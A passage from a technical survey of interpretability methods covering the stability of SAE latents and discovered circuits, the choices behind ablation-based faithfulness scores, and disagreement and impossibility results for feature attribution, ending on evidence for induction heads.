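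The number of runs limits what the analyst can claim. If a latent recurs in all $n$ other runs, the 95% lower bound on its reappearance probability is $0.05^{1/n}$, which is only 0.22 for two other runs and 0.69 for eight. Showing that a latent meets Gerasimov and colleagues' standard of 0.95 would take 59 other runs, with the latent recurring in every one. Few analysts will train that many SAEs, but eight other runs can distinguish a latent that nearly always recurs from one that hardly ever does.

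If the latent does not recur, the analyst can test whether latents in the other runs span its direction and, if they do, make a claim about the subspace. The description of the latent may still be accurate. Paulo and Belrose's example was active on country names in Supreme Court citations, but a single run is no reason to call it one of the network's own units.

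## Varying data, ablation and metric in circuit discovery

Researchers can test a circuit much as they test a latent, by repeating the search with something changed and checking which edges it finds again. A circuit search has more settings to vary than an SAE's training run, including the data, the ablation and the metric.

### From edge scores to a circuit

Automated discovery usually scores every edge on every prompt, averages the scores, and keeps the edges above a cutoff. The score estimates the edge's indirect effect, the change in the output when only that edge carries information from a corrupted prompt. Let $x$ be a clean prompt and $x'$ its corrupted partner. Let $m_e(x)$ be what edge $e$ normally carries on $x$, and let $Y(x, m)$ be the output measure when the network runs on $x$ with the edge forced to carry $m$. The indirect effect is

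$$S_e(x, x') = Y(x, m_e(x')) - Y(x, m_e(x)).$$

If the logit difference is 3.5 on a sentence about John and Mary, and drops to 3.1 when one edge's value is replaced with its value from the three-name sentence, that edge has an effect of −0.4.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the intervention with a gradient:

$$S_e(x, x') \approx \big(m_e(x') - m_e(x)\big) \cdot \nabla_{m_e} Y(x).$$

Edge attribution patching (EAP) goes wrong when the output levels off. Suppose the output measure is $\min(a, 1)$, where the activation $a$ is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The true effect is −1, but the gradient at $a = 2$ is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. The integrated-gradients version (EAP-IG) averages the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted states. The gradient is 0 for half the way and 1 for the other half, so the score is $0.5 \times (-2)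 = -1$, which matches the true effect. One variant of EAP-IG moves between the two inputs and another between the two sets of activations, and they can score the same edge differently.

ACDC works without a separate list of scores. It starts with the whole network and moves backwards from the output, ablating one edge at a time on top of those it has already removed. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, state the rule in terms of the loss $D(C)$, which measures how far the predictions of circuit $C$ are from the full network's. ACDC drops an edge for good if

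$$D(C \setminus \{e\}) - D(C) < \tau.$$

Whether ACDC removes an edge depends on which edges it has already removed. If two edges perform the same function, ACDC can remove the first because the second still performs it, but must then keep the second. Testing them in the opposite order would keep the first instead.

Choices at every step of circuit discovery can change the result. The corrupted prompt, the replacement value and the output measure define the effect being measured, and the estimator adds error. The average effect depends on the prompts and on whether the analyst uses a mean or a median. With a cutoff, a small difference in score can decide whether an edge is included. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) replaces the average by finding a circuit for each prompt and keeping the components that appear in at least a set share of these circuits. A component with a huge effect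 on one prompt in ten could have a high average but appear in too few circuits to be kept.

### Six choices behind a faithfulness score

After finding a circuit, researchers ablate the rest of the network and measure what survives. The score depends on the ablation. Zhang and Nanda had already compared several ways of ablating, and Miller and colleagues studied a larger set of variations, defining an ablation by six choices:

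1. the size of the units, such as layers, attention heads or neurons
2. whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
3. the replacement value (zero, an average, random noise or the value from another prompt)
4. whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
5. whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
6. whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

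The table gives the choices made in the seven earlier studies they compared, with the fifth and sixth choices together in the last column.

| Task or method studied | Units | Ablated part | Replacement value | Positions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Nodes | Clean prompt | All | Repair the circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Nodes | Clean prompt | Some | Repair the circuit |
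| Indirect object identification | Heads | Nodes (paths in the search) | Average | Some | Damage the rest |
| ACDC | Heads, MLPs | Edges | Corrupted prompt | All | Damage the rest |
| Python documentation | Heads | Nodes | Clean prompt | All (some in the search) | Repair the circuit |
| Greater-than | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted prompt | All | Damage the rest |
| Athletes' sports | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted prompt | Some | Damage the rest |

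The two tests in the last column are not equivalent. When researchers restore a circuit to its clean values in a corrupted run, the clean signal can also spread through edges outside the circuit, so they may attribute effects to the circuit that other parts of the model produce. Corrupting everything outside the circuit in a clean run prevents this.

Miller and colleagues then tested the published circuit for indirect object identification in several ways. Its faithfulness score is the percentage of the logit difference recovered,

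$$100 \times \frac{F_{\text{correct}} - F_{\text{incorrect}}}{M_{\text{correct}} - M_{\text{incorrect}}},$$

where $M$ stands for the full network's logits and $F$ for the logits after ablation. The original figure was 87%, from ablating nodes with averages at specific positions. When they ablated edges at specific positions, which is the closest match to how Wang and colleagues had defined the circuit, the median score rose to well over 100%. The circuit then favoured the right name more strongly than the whole network did. Values from other prompts lowered the score, though the drop was statistically clear only for nodes. Ablating at every position also lowered it, and computing the averages from more three-name sentences raised it.

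The order of averaging also affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. For example, if the full network's differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the averages are 2.25 and 2, which gives 89%. Taking the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that taking percentages first also raised the real circuit's score. Its scores on single sentences varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can look good even when the circuit gets many sentences badly wrong.

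The replacement values used in an ablation can themselves carry information. In the task about athletes, the network must identify an athlete's sport as football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues ablated the entire network with average values, it was right about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used values from corrupted prompts, it was right 0% of the time, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport.

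Li and Janson distinguish two ways that ablating a component can do damage. It deletes the component's information about the input, and the replacement value can insert false or inconsistent information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they train a constant replacement value to do the least possible harm. For the typical component of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, this "optimal ablation" did 11% as much damage as replacement with zeros, 18% as much as replacement with values from random prompts and 33% as much as replacement with averages. All four methods remove all of the component's information about the input, so the extra damage from the other three must come from spoofing.

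The published circuit also compares better with the alternatives under optimal ablation. Under the other ablations, a search could find smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the published one, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method because Wang and colleagues had studied the mechanism closely. That argument assumes that the published circuit is a good one, which is part of what the score should test.

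More recent results show the same sensitivity in other models. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, applied a patching test and a zero-ablation test to circuits for twelve combinations of model and task. All twelve scored at least 0.91 on the patching test, but their scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00 on the zero-ablation test, which sets activations outside the circuit to zero.

A researcher with one circuit and one faithfulness score should therefore report the metric and all six choices alongside the score. If the claim is about particular edges, the test should ablate edges.

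### Drawing the prompts again

Méloux and colleagues examined the step before a circuit is scored, measuring the exact indirect effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification and greater-than tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean.

A cutoff magnifies this variation. Suppose an edge has a mean effect of 0.11, the cutoff is 0.10, and the analyst averages the effect over a sample of 100 prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average has a standard error of 0.0055, and the edge misses the cutoff in about 3% of samples. If the standard deviation is one and a half times the mean, the standard error is 0.0165, and the edge misses the cutoff in about 27% of samples. A circuit with many edges near the cutoff will change with every new sample, even if the network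 processes all the prompts the same way.

To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples for each model and task. A bootstrap sample draws prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between the resulting circuits.

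| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small, subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, indirect object | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
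| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subject–verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues infer that individual edges depend on the sample, while the general mechanism stays the same when prompts are reworded. The comparison between conditions is less secure than the low bootstrap figures themselves. On indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for new datasets and 16% for paraphrases. Drawing the same prompts in different proportions seems unlikely to cause such a large gap, so the conditions may have differed in some other way.

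Changing the method had a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven configurations of EAP and its variants were each compared with the median circuit of the seven. On the greater-than task, the lowest overlap was 0.086, for a configuration that combined scores by their median instead of their sum and used corrupted prompts instead of averages. The two circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared only three, yet both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. On indirect object identification, the lowest overlap was 0.071. Those circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they provide little evidence about how it performs the task.

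Other studies report more stable circuits. *CircuitKIT* found average overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across three seeds for its twelve combinations. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used three seeds and different subsets of the data to search for circuits that track whether a noun refers to something alive, and found overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0. Three runs are far fewer than 100, but these results make it hard to generalise from the Llama figures to all circuit discovery. Mahale, who crossed all the choices at once, also found the circuits more stable than random ones of the same size.

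Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.8 means they share 89% of their edges. Only one of the eight bootstrap results in the table meets this standard. If a circuit falls short, an analyst can still report the recurring edges and how often each one appears.

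Passing these robustness tests would not show that a circuit is the only one that satisfies the criteria. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which they measured, from non-identifiability. Instability may come from too few prompts or a noisy estimator, in which case better data or methods could reduce it. Non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data, because several circuits would still satisfy the criteria. Stability does not rule out non-identifiability, since a fixed procedure with unlimited prompts would settle on one circuit even if others were just as good. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers formal guarantees that a discovered circuit is stable, but these address only instability.

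### Errors that survive averaging

More prompts reduce random error, but EAP and other forms of attribution patching also make systematic errors. Zhang and Wang derive the size of the error when an analyst changes one component's activation by $\delta$. If $g$ is the gradient of the output measure and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives, the true effect is

$$g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{a remainder}.$$

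Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The second describes how the rest of the network bends the response, and dividing its size by the size of the first gives a warning score:

$$R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|g \cdot \delta|}.$$

In Pythia 410M, flagging every component with $R$ above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. The rule also gave many false alarms, since it flagged 40% of all components and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score still saves work, because the analyst can run exact patching on only the flagged components.

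Adding the missing term usually helps, but on indirect object identification in Pythia 410M it raised the average error for the five most important components from 22% to 47%, because the change in activation was too large for a single correction. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution patching's errors are systematic. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and a component misjudged on one set of prompts tended to be misjudged in the same direction on another. Averaging over more prompts therefore makes the estimate more precise without removing the error. They measured the errors exactly on a few prompts and used them to correct the average effects on other prompts. For factual questions in two Qwen models,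 this reduced the error by 75–79%.

Bootstrap samples all contain this error, so an EAP circuit could pass the 0.8 standard and still leave out the same important edge each time. Someone with such a circuit should patch a sample of edges exactly, including some just below the cutoff, where a modest error determines whether an edge is included.

### Different edges, same function

Low overlap might mean that the network has several mechanisms, or that the search picks different edges from one mechanism. Makou and colleagues designed a study to distinguish these explanations. Their main task was to copy a sequence of unrelated words, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should produce "D", whatever the words are. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a control condition that sampled words according to their natural frequency. They ran ACDC on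 three fresh datasets per condition for each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced $5 \times 3 \times 5 = 75$ circuits.

The circuits looked specialised because, in every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. An analyst who had found only one circuit per band could have concluded that the network uses different mechanisms to copy rare and common words.

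Makou and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other conditions. In the four larger models, circuits averaged 88–96% accuracy on the condition they came from and 86–95% on the others. Repeated searches within a band also produced circuits that differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.39 within a band and 0.37 between bands. Yet circuits kept essentially all their accuracy when tested on another dataset from their own band.

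The edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of the circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Adding every edge found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the models with more than 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in every condition can therefore discard most of a working mechanism. If two edges can substitute for each other, neither may appear in every circuit.

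In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands of words scored 92% on the two more common bands, but circuits for the common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. Even so, a circuit found using only common words would have poorly explained how this model copies rare words.

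A test that never finds a difference would also have produced these results, so they built a positive control. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorised table instead. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the later attention heads damaged copying but not table lookup, and ablating the later MLP blocks did the reverse, so the two rules used different parts of the model.

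On these six models, the same procedure found the difference. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, which is not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes. A circuit scored 99.9% on its own rule and 58% on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. The control shows that the tests can detect a large difference in a small network. They could still miss a subtle one, such as a difference in the token positions where an edge matters, because ACDC kept or dropped each edge at all positions together.

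A second task, subject–verb agreement, gave a similar result. Circuits did better on their own band than on others by 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, and the advantage was statistically reliable in only one of the five models. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a related pattern for circuits made of SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits found from two samples of examples had edge overlaps of 0.58 to 0.77, but the steering vectors built from them (vectors added to activations to change a model's behaviour) had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. Each vector averages over many latents, so changing a few edges makes little difference to it.

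These results weaken the case that low overlap means different mechanisms, but they don't establish that all faithful circuits share a mechanism. Makou and colleagues had a common core as evidence of a shared mechanism, whereas *CircuitKIT* describes a circuit for indirect object identification that was as faithful as the others and contained none of the published heads. Without shared parts, equal faithfulness is not evidence of a shared mechanism. A researcher with two different circuits should run each on the other's prompts and then test the edges they share before interpreting the difference.

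### Testing the edges or only their sources

The score can also obscure how much a circuit's edges contribute. In an edge-level test, only the selected edges carry clean information. A source-level test is more lenient because if a circuit includes one edge from a head, all of that head's edges carry clean information, even those the search rejected.

Makou and colleagues compared the two tests on the core found in all five conditions. The source-level test gave higher accuracy in every model, by 22 percentage points in the smallest and 85 in the largest. In the largest model, accuracy was only about 12% when they kept just the core's edges, but a researcher who ran only the source-level test would have called the core nearly complete.

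A high source-level score supports a claim that certain heads and MLP blocks are sufficient when they can send information anywhere, but it doesn't support a wiring diagram. Anyone publishing a wiring diagram from a single search should test the edges directly and repeat the search on new data. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges found in most of them. In their experiments, combining searches raised accuracy by about five percentage points. All 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten hours each, so running three searches is practical for a small model but could require much more compute for a large one.

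## Comparing feature-attribution methods

Two attribution methods can divide the responsibility for one output differently, with no error in either calculation, because they define an input's share differently.

### Four answers for one function

For example, the function $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ returns the larger of two numbers, so its output at $(3, 2)$ is 3. Most attribution methods need a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of signal. Here the baseline is $(0, 0)$.

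| Method | Shares of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (3, 0) | If the output kept changing at its present rate, how much would go as each input fell to zero? |
| Integrated gradients | (3, 0) | As all the inputs grow together from the baseline, how much of the rise comes through each? |
| Shapley values | (2, 1) | If the inputs arrive one by one, how much does each add, averaged over every order of arrival? |
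| Removing one input at a time | (1, 0) | How much would the output drop if only this input went back to the baseline? |

The gradient at $(3, 2)$ is $(1, 0)$, because only the larger number affects the output. It is the same all along the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 2)$, so the two gradient methods agree. The Shapley values average each input's contribution over both orders of adding the inputs. If $x_1$ is added first, it contributes 3 and $x_2$ then contributes nothing. If $x_2$ is added first, it contributes 2 and $x_1$ then contributes 1. The averages are 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. Removing $x_1$ alone lowers the output from 3 to 2, and removing $x_2$ alone changes nothing.

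All four methods rank $x_1$ first, but only the Shapley values give $x_2$ any credit. Like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, $x_2$ matters only when $x_1$ is missing. Removing one input at a time does even worse at $(3, 3)$, where it gives both inputs zero credit.

Changing the baseline can eliminate the disagreement. With a baseline of $(0, 2)$, integrated gradients, Shapley values and removal all give $(1, 0)$. They agree because only $x_1$ now differs from the baseline, so each method attributes the entire change in output to it.

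### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often feature-attribution methods disagree in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had seen the methods conflict. Nearly all the interviewees thought raw scores could not be compared between methods, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

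Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top $k$ features that two methods share. Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to be in the same position, sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two compare how the methods order a chosen set of features, one by rank correlation and the other by the fraction of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

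One study applied six feature-attribution methods to two tables of personal data, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. Three of the methods were the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The fourth, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The other two were LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values in a similar way.

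On the news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On the photographs, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels, while LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole image segments, had a correlation of 0.90.

Some of these figures need to be compared with chance. For one of the tables, on criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Two random lists of five out of seven share 71% of their entries on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 there is no better than chance. Rank agreement, by contrast, can understate how similar two lists are. If two methods list the same 11 words in the same order, except that one moves the last word to the front, their rank agreement is zero because no word keeps its position.

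In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. In about a third of cases they chose based on the method's theory or publication date, and in another third they chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because people often use attribution to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring the explanations' fidelity to the model.

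### Rank correlation on text classifiers

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) used Kendall's rank correlation to compare five methods on two kinds of text classifier. The average correlation between methods was 0.43 for a BiLSTM, an older design that reads text in sequence, and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. These averages leave out pairs in which one method is built on the other, which agreed much better. On DistilBERT, integrated gradients correlated at 0.39 to 0.55 with Grad-SHAP, which is based on it. Yet Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which both approximate Shapley values, correlated at only 0.04 to 0.18.

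Neely and colleagues found that established attribution methods don't correlate with one another. Critics of attention weights, which record how much a model draws on each word, had commonly argued that the weights can't explain a prediction because they don't correlate with those methods. Nearly every method in the study would fail by that standard. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement is the wrong test, because a prediction may have many equally faithful rankings of the words by importance.

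Low correlation can also exaggerate how much attribution methods disagree. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) give the example of a film-review sentence in which almost every method highlights the word "technically", although the average correlation between methods is 0.01. They recommend checking explanations against human intuition for the task at hand, alongside other diagnostic tests. An explanation that matches intuition is plausible, but it may still misdescribe the network.

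### Measurements since 2024

More recent work on language models also finds groups of methods whose members agree with one another. On news summaries, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) reports a rank correlation of 0.64 between attention and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those on a baseline input, but only 0.10 between attention and LIME.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares scores for SAE latents instead of words. It ranks 116 latents by their importance to a small network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. Scores from integrated gradients, another gradient method and SHAP correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, and the two gradient methods agreed strongly. The weights of a probe on the same latents had almost no correlation with any of these scores (at most 0.04). Choosing important latents by probe weight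 would therefore have produced a set largely unrelated to those chosen by the other three methods.

*DMDIntel* (2026) reports that, in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, SHAP was better than integrated gradients at identifying the words expected to matter. This evidence is weak because it comes from example sentences in a paper promoting another method.

Attribution methods can disagree because one is flawed, not only because they answer different questions. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it at each layer by a fixed rule. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes two attention networks that compute the same function but multiply their matrices in a different order. LRP gave them different attributions, so its result depended on how the calculation was written. The choice of rule also affected how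 well LRP agreed with the scores from removing one word at a time. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for one version of LRP and 0.22 for a version that treats the attention step differently.

### Attribution as local approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that eight popular methods do the same thing in different places. Each replaces the network $f$ near the input $x_0$ with a linear model $g$, chosen to minimize the average mismatch

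$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big].$$

The random change $\xi$ determines which nearby inputs count, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch on them. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

| Method | Inputs near $x_0$ that count | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random changes | Slope |
| SmoothGrad | Larger random changes | Slope |
| Gradient times input | Copies scaled down very slightly | Slope |
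| Integrated gradients | Copies scaled by anything from 0 to 1 | Slope |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Copies with random sets of features zeroed, weighted differently by each method | Output |
| Removing one input at a time | Copies that differ in one feature | Output |

(The eighth method, C-LIME, uses the same inputs as SmoothGrad but matches the output.) DeepLIFT, GradCAM and guided backpropagation do not fit the scheme.

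Han and colleagues also proved that no method can be best everywhere. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest largest-error any linear model could achieve over all inputs. For example, $g = x_1$ matches $\max(x_1, x_2)$ exactly near $(3, 2)$, but at $(0, 2)$ it gives 0 instead of 2.

Attribution methods can conflict even on a linear network, because some return its weights and others return the weights multiplied by the input. For $f = 5x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 10)$, the gradient is $(5, 1)$ and gradient times input is $(5, 10)$, so the two methods rank the features in opposite order. Krishna and colleagues found the same split on their tabular data. The gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other.

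### Impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether attributions reveal how the output would respond if someone changed a feature. They studied methods with two properties often cited as strengths. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(\text{baseline})].$$

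An attribution method is linear if, when the network adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

A case with one input shows the difficulty. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and compare

$$f_1(t) = 0, \qquad f_2(t) = |2t - 1| - 1, \qquad f_3(t) = 1 - |2t - 1|.$$

All three functions are 0 at both points, so every complete method attributes 0 to the input. Integrated gradients and SHAP therefore agree, but they don't distinguish the three functions, even though $f_1$ is flat, $f_2$ is rising with slope 2 and $f_3$ is falling with slope 2 at $t = 1$.

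The general theorem considers any test that uses the attribution to decide between two ways the output might respond. Its specificity (the rate of correct negatives) and sensitivity (the rate of correct positives) satisfy

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which a coin toss also achieves. The theorem holds under these conditions:

1. The method is complete and linear.
2. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question.
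3. The network could be any member of a class rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size form such a class.
4. The analyst has only the attribution to go on, and the test has to work for every network in the class.

The theorem does not apply to linear networks, and the plain gradient correctly shows the effect of a small enough change. The proof does not directly cover binary features, such as a word that is either present or masked. Because of the fourth condition, the theorem also does not settle whether trained networks are easier to interpret than the worst case.

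Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks, none of them language models, on each of eight datasets. They changed features directly to measure each network's true response, then checked whether the attributions would have predicted it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on single pixels.

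Later results describe what extra knowledge would help. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows the functions the model could be to a less complex set. A gradient at one point is uninformative if all we know is that the function is differentiable. It becomes informative if we also know that the function's slope and curvature are small, or that the explanation holds throughout a region. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution can fail even on very simple functions when features are correlated, and that scoring groups of features can avoid this. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also identifies correlated features as a cause of failure, but it describes instability between different trained models, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' problem exists within a single model.

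### Averaging, benchmarks and choosing by question

Averaging the four answers for the maximum function gives $(2.25, 0.25)$, which is not the answer to any of the four questions. The shares add up to 2.5, although the output is 3. The average also depends on which methods are included. Leaving out one of the two identical gradient answers changes it to $(2, 0.33)$. Averaging makes sense when the answers are estimates of one quantity with separate random errors, as with several runs of KernelSHAP. The averaged circuit scores that did well on MIB were closer to this case, since the scores being averaged all estimated the effect of the same edges on the same output.

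A second response is to choose the method that scores best on a faithfulness benchmark. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses two typical tests on six language models. A deletion test removes words in order of importance and records how the output changes. A sufficiency test keeps only the top words and measures how much of the evidence for the output remains. A deletion test could not distinguish our four methods on the maximum function, because all four would rank $x_1$ first.

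Methods also score better on tests that resemble them. When Han and colleagues set the supposedly unimportant features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times input and single-feature removal did best. When they added random noise to those features instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. On tabular data, *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* finds that the metrics themselves conflict, so using a benchmark to settle a disagreement between methods can introduce a disagreement between metrics. Randomizing the network's weights can reveal that a method ignores them, but it can't show which of the methods that pass is best.

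Choosing a method to suit the question is the best of these responses, and it often makes an attribution method unnecessary. To learn what happens without a word, an analyst can remove it and run the network. To learn how the output responds over a range of values, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend trying many of them. For ten features, they estimate that detecting a small effect more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs, given a limit on how fast the output can change. Shapley values and integrated gradients remain useful for dividing a total among features, if the analyst can justify the baseline.

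*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that approximate explanations can still advance science if researchers treat them as hypotheses and test them. The paper is mainly about using models to learn about the world, for example in biomedicine. The same approach works for claims about a network, which researchers can test by intervening on the network itself.

### When agreement carries weight

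Agreement between integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP is weak evidence because Grad-SHAP is built from integrated gradients. Methods can also share a baseline, which is harder to notice. Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline for every method that needed one, so an odd response to padding by the model could have affected several methods at once. Completeness can also force methods to agree, as it did for the three functions of one input.

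Agreement is more informative between methods that compute their scores differently, such as taking the gradient at the real input and replacing words with each of two different substitutes. Exact agreement is also stronger evidence than partial overlap. In a 20-word sentence, two unrelated rankings put the same word first 5% of the time, but they share at least one of their top five words about 81% of the time. The methods should also stop agreeing on a word when the prediction depends on something else, as Schuster and Boge require.

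An analyst can also learn about the network from how closely the methods agree. If $f$ is linear and the baseline is zero, all four methods in the first table give the same shares. Close agreement among them on a real prediction suggests that the features contribute more or less separately, at a steady rate. If removal gives much smaller shares than the Shapley values, the features are probably redundant. Much larger shares suggest that the features work only in combination. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(3, 2)$, removal gives each input the full 6, while the Shapley values give each 3. When there is such a gap, the analyst can remove features in pairs to find which ones interact.

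## Testing one mechanism with different kinds of method

Researchers have studied several mechanisms with more than one kind of method. They learned most from experiments where the competing explanations predicted different results.

### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Smith" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, the head finds that place when "Mrs" comes up again and makes the model more likely to predict "Smith". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that these heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th.

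They offered six lines of evidence and rated how well each supported the claim.

| Evidence | Small models without MLP blocks | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form just when in-context learning improves | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Making the heads easier to form brings the improvement forward | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | No data |
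| Some of the heads also do abstract tasks, such as translation | – | – | Plausibility |
| The weights show how the heads work | Weak | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones on many measurements | – | – | Analogy |

The evidence is much weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues point out that a model might learn at some moment to combine heads in different layers, which could produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. In-context learning would then improve just as induction heads formed, even if the other mechanisms caused most of the improvement. A one-layer transformer normally can't form induction heads, and when they altered the architecture so that it could, its in-context learning improved too. This shows that induction heads are enough to produce the improvement, but larger models may also produce it in other ways. Ablations could show how much induction heads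 contribute, but they had none for their large models. The last row adds little evidence because it extrapolates from the others.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reports ablations on 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters and includes a rival explanation. Function vector heads carry a compact code for the task that a prompt demonstrates. To find them, researchers average a head's output over prompts with correct examples, insert the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and check whether the right answer becomes more likely. Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy, or how often a model gets a new case right after seeing ten examples.

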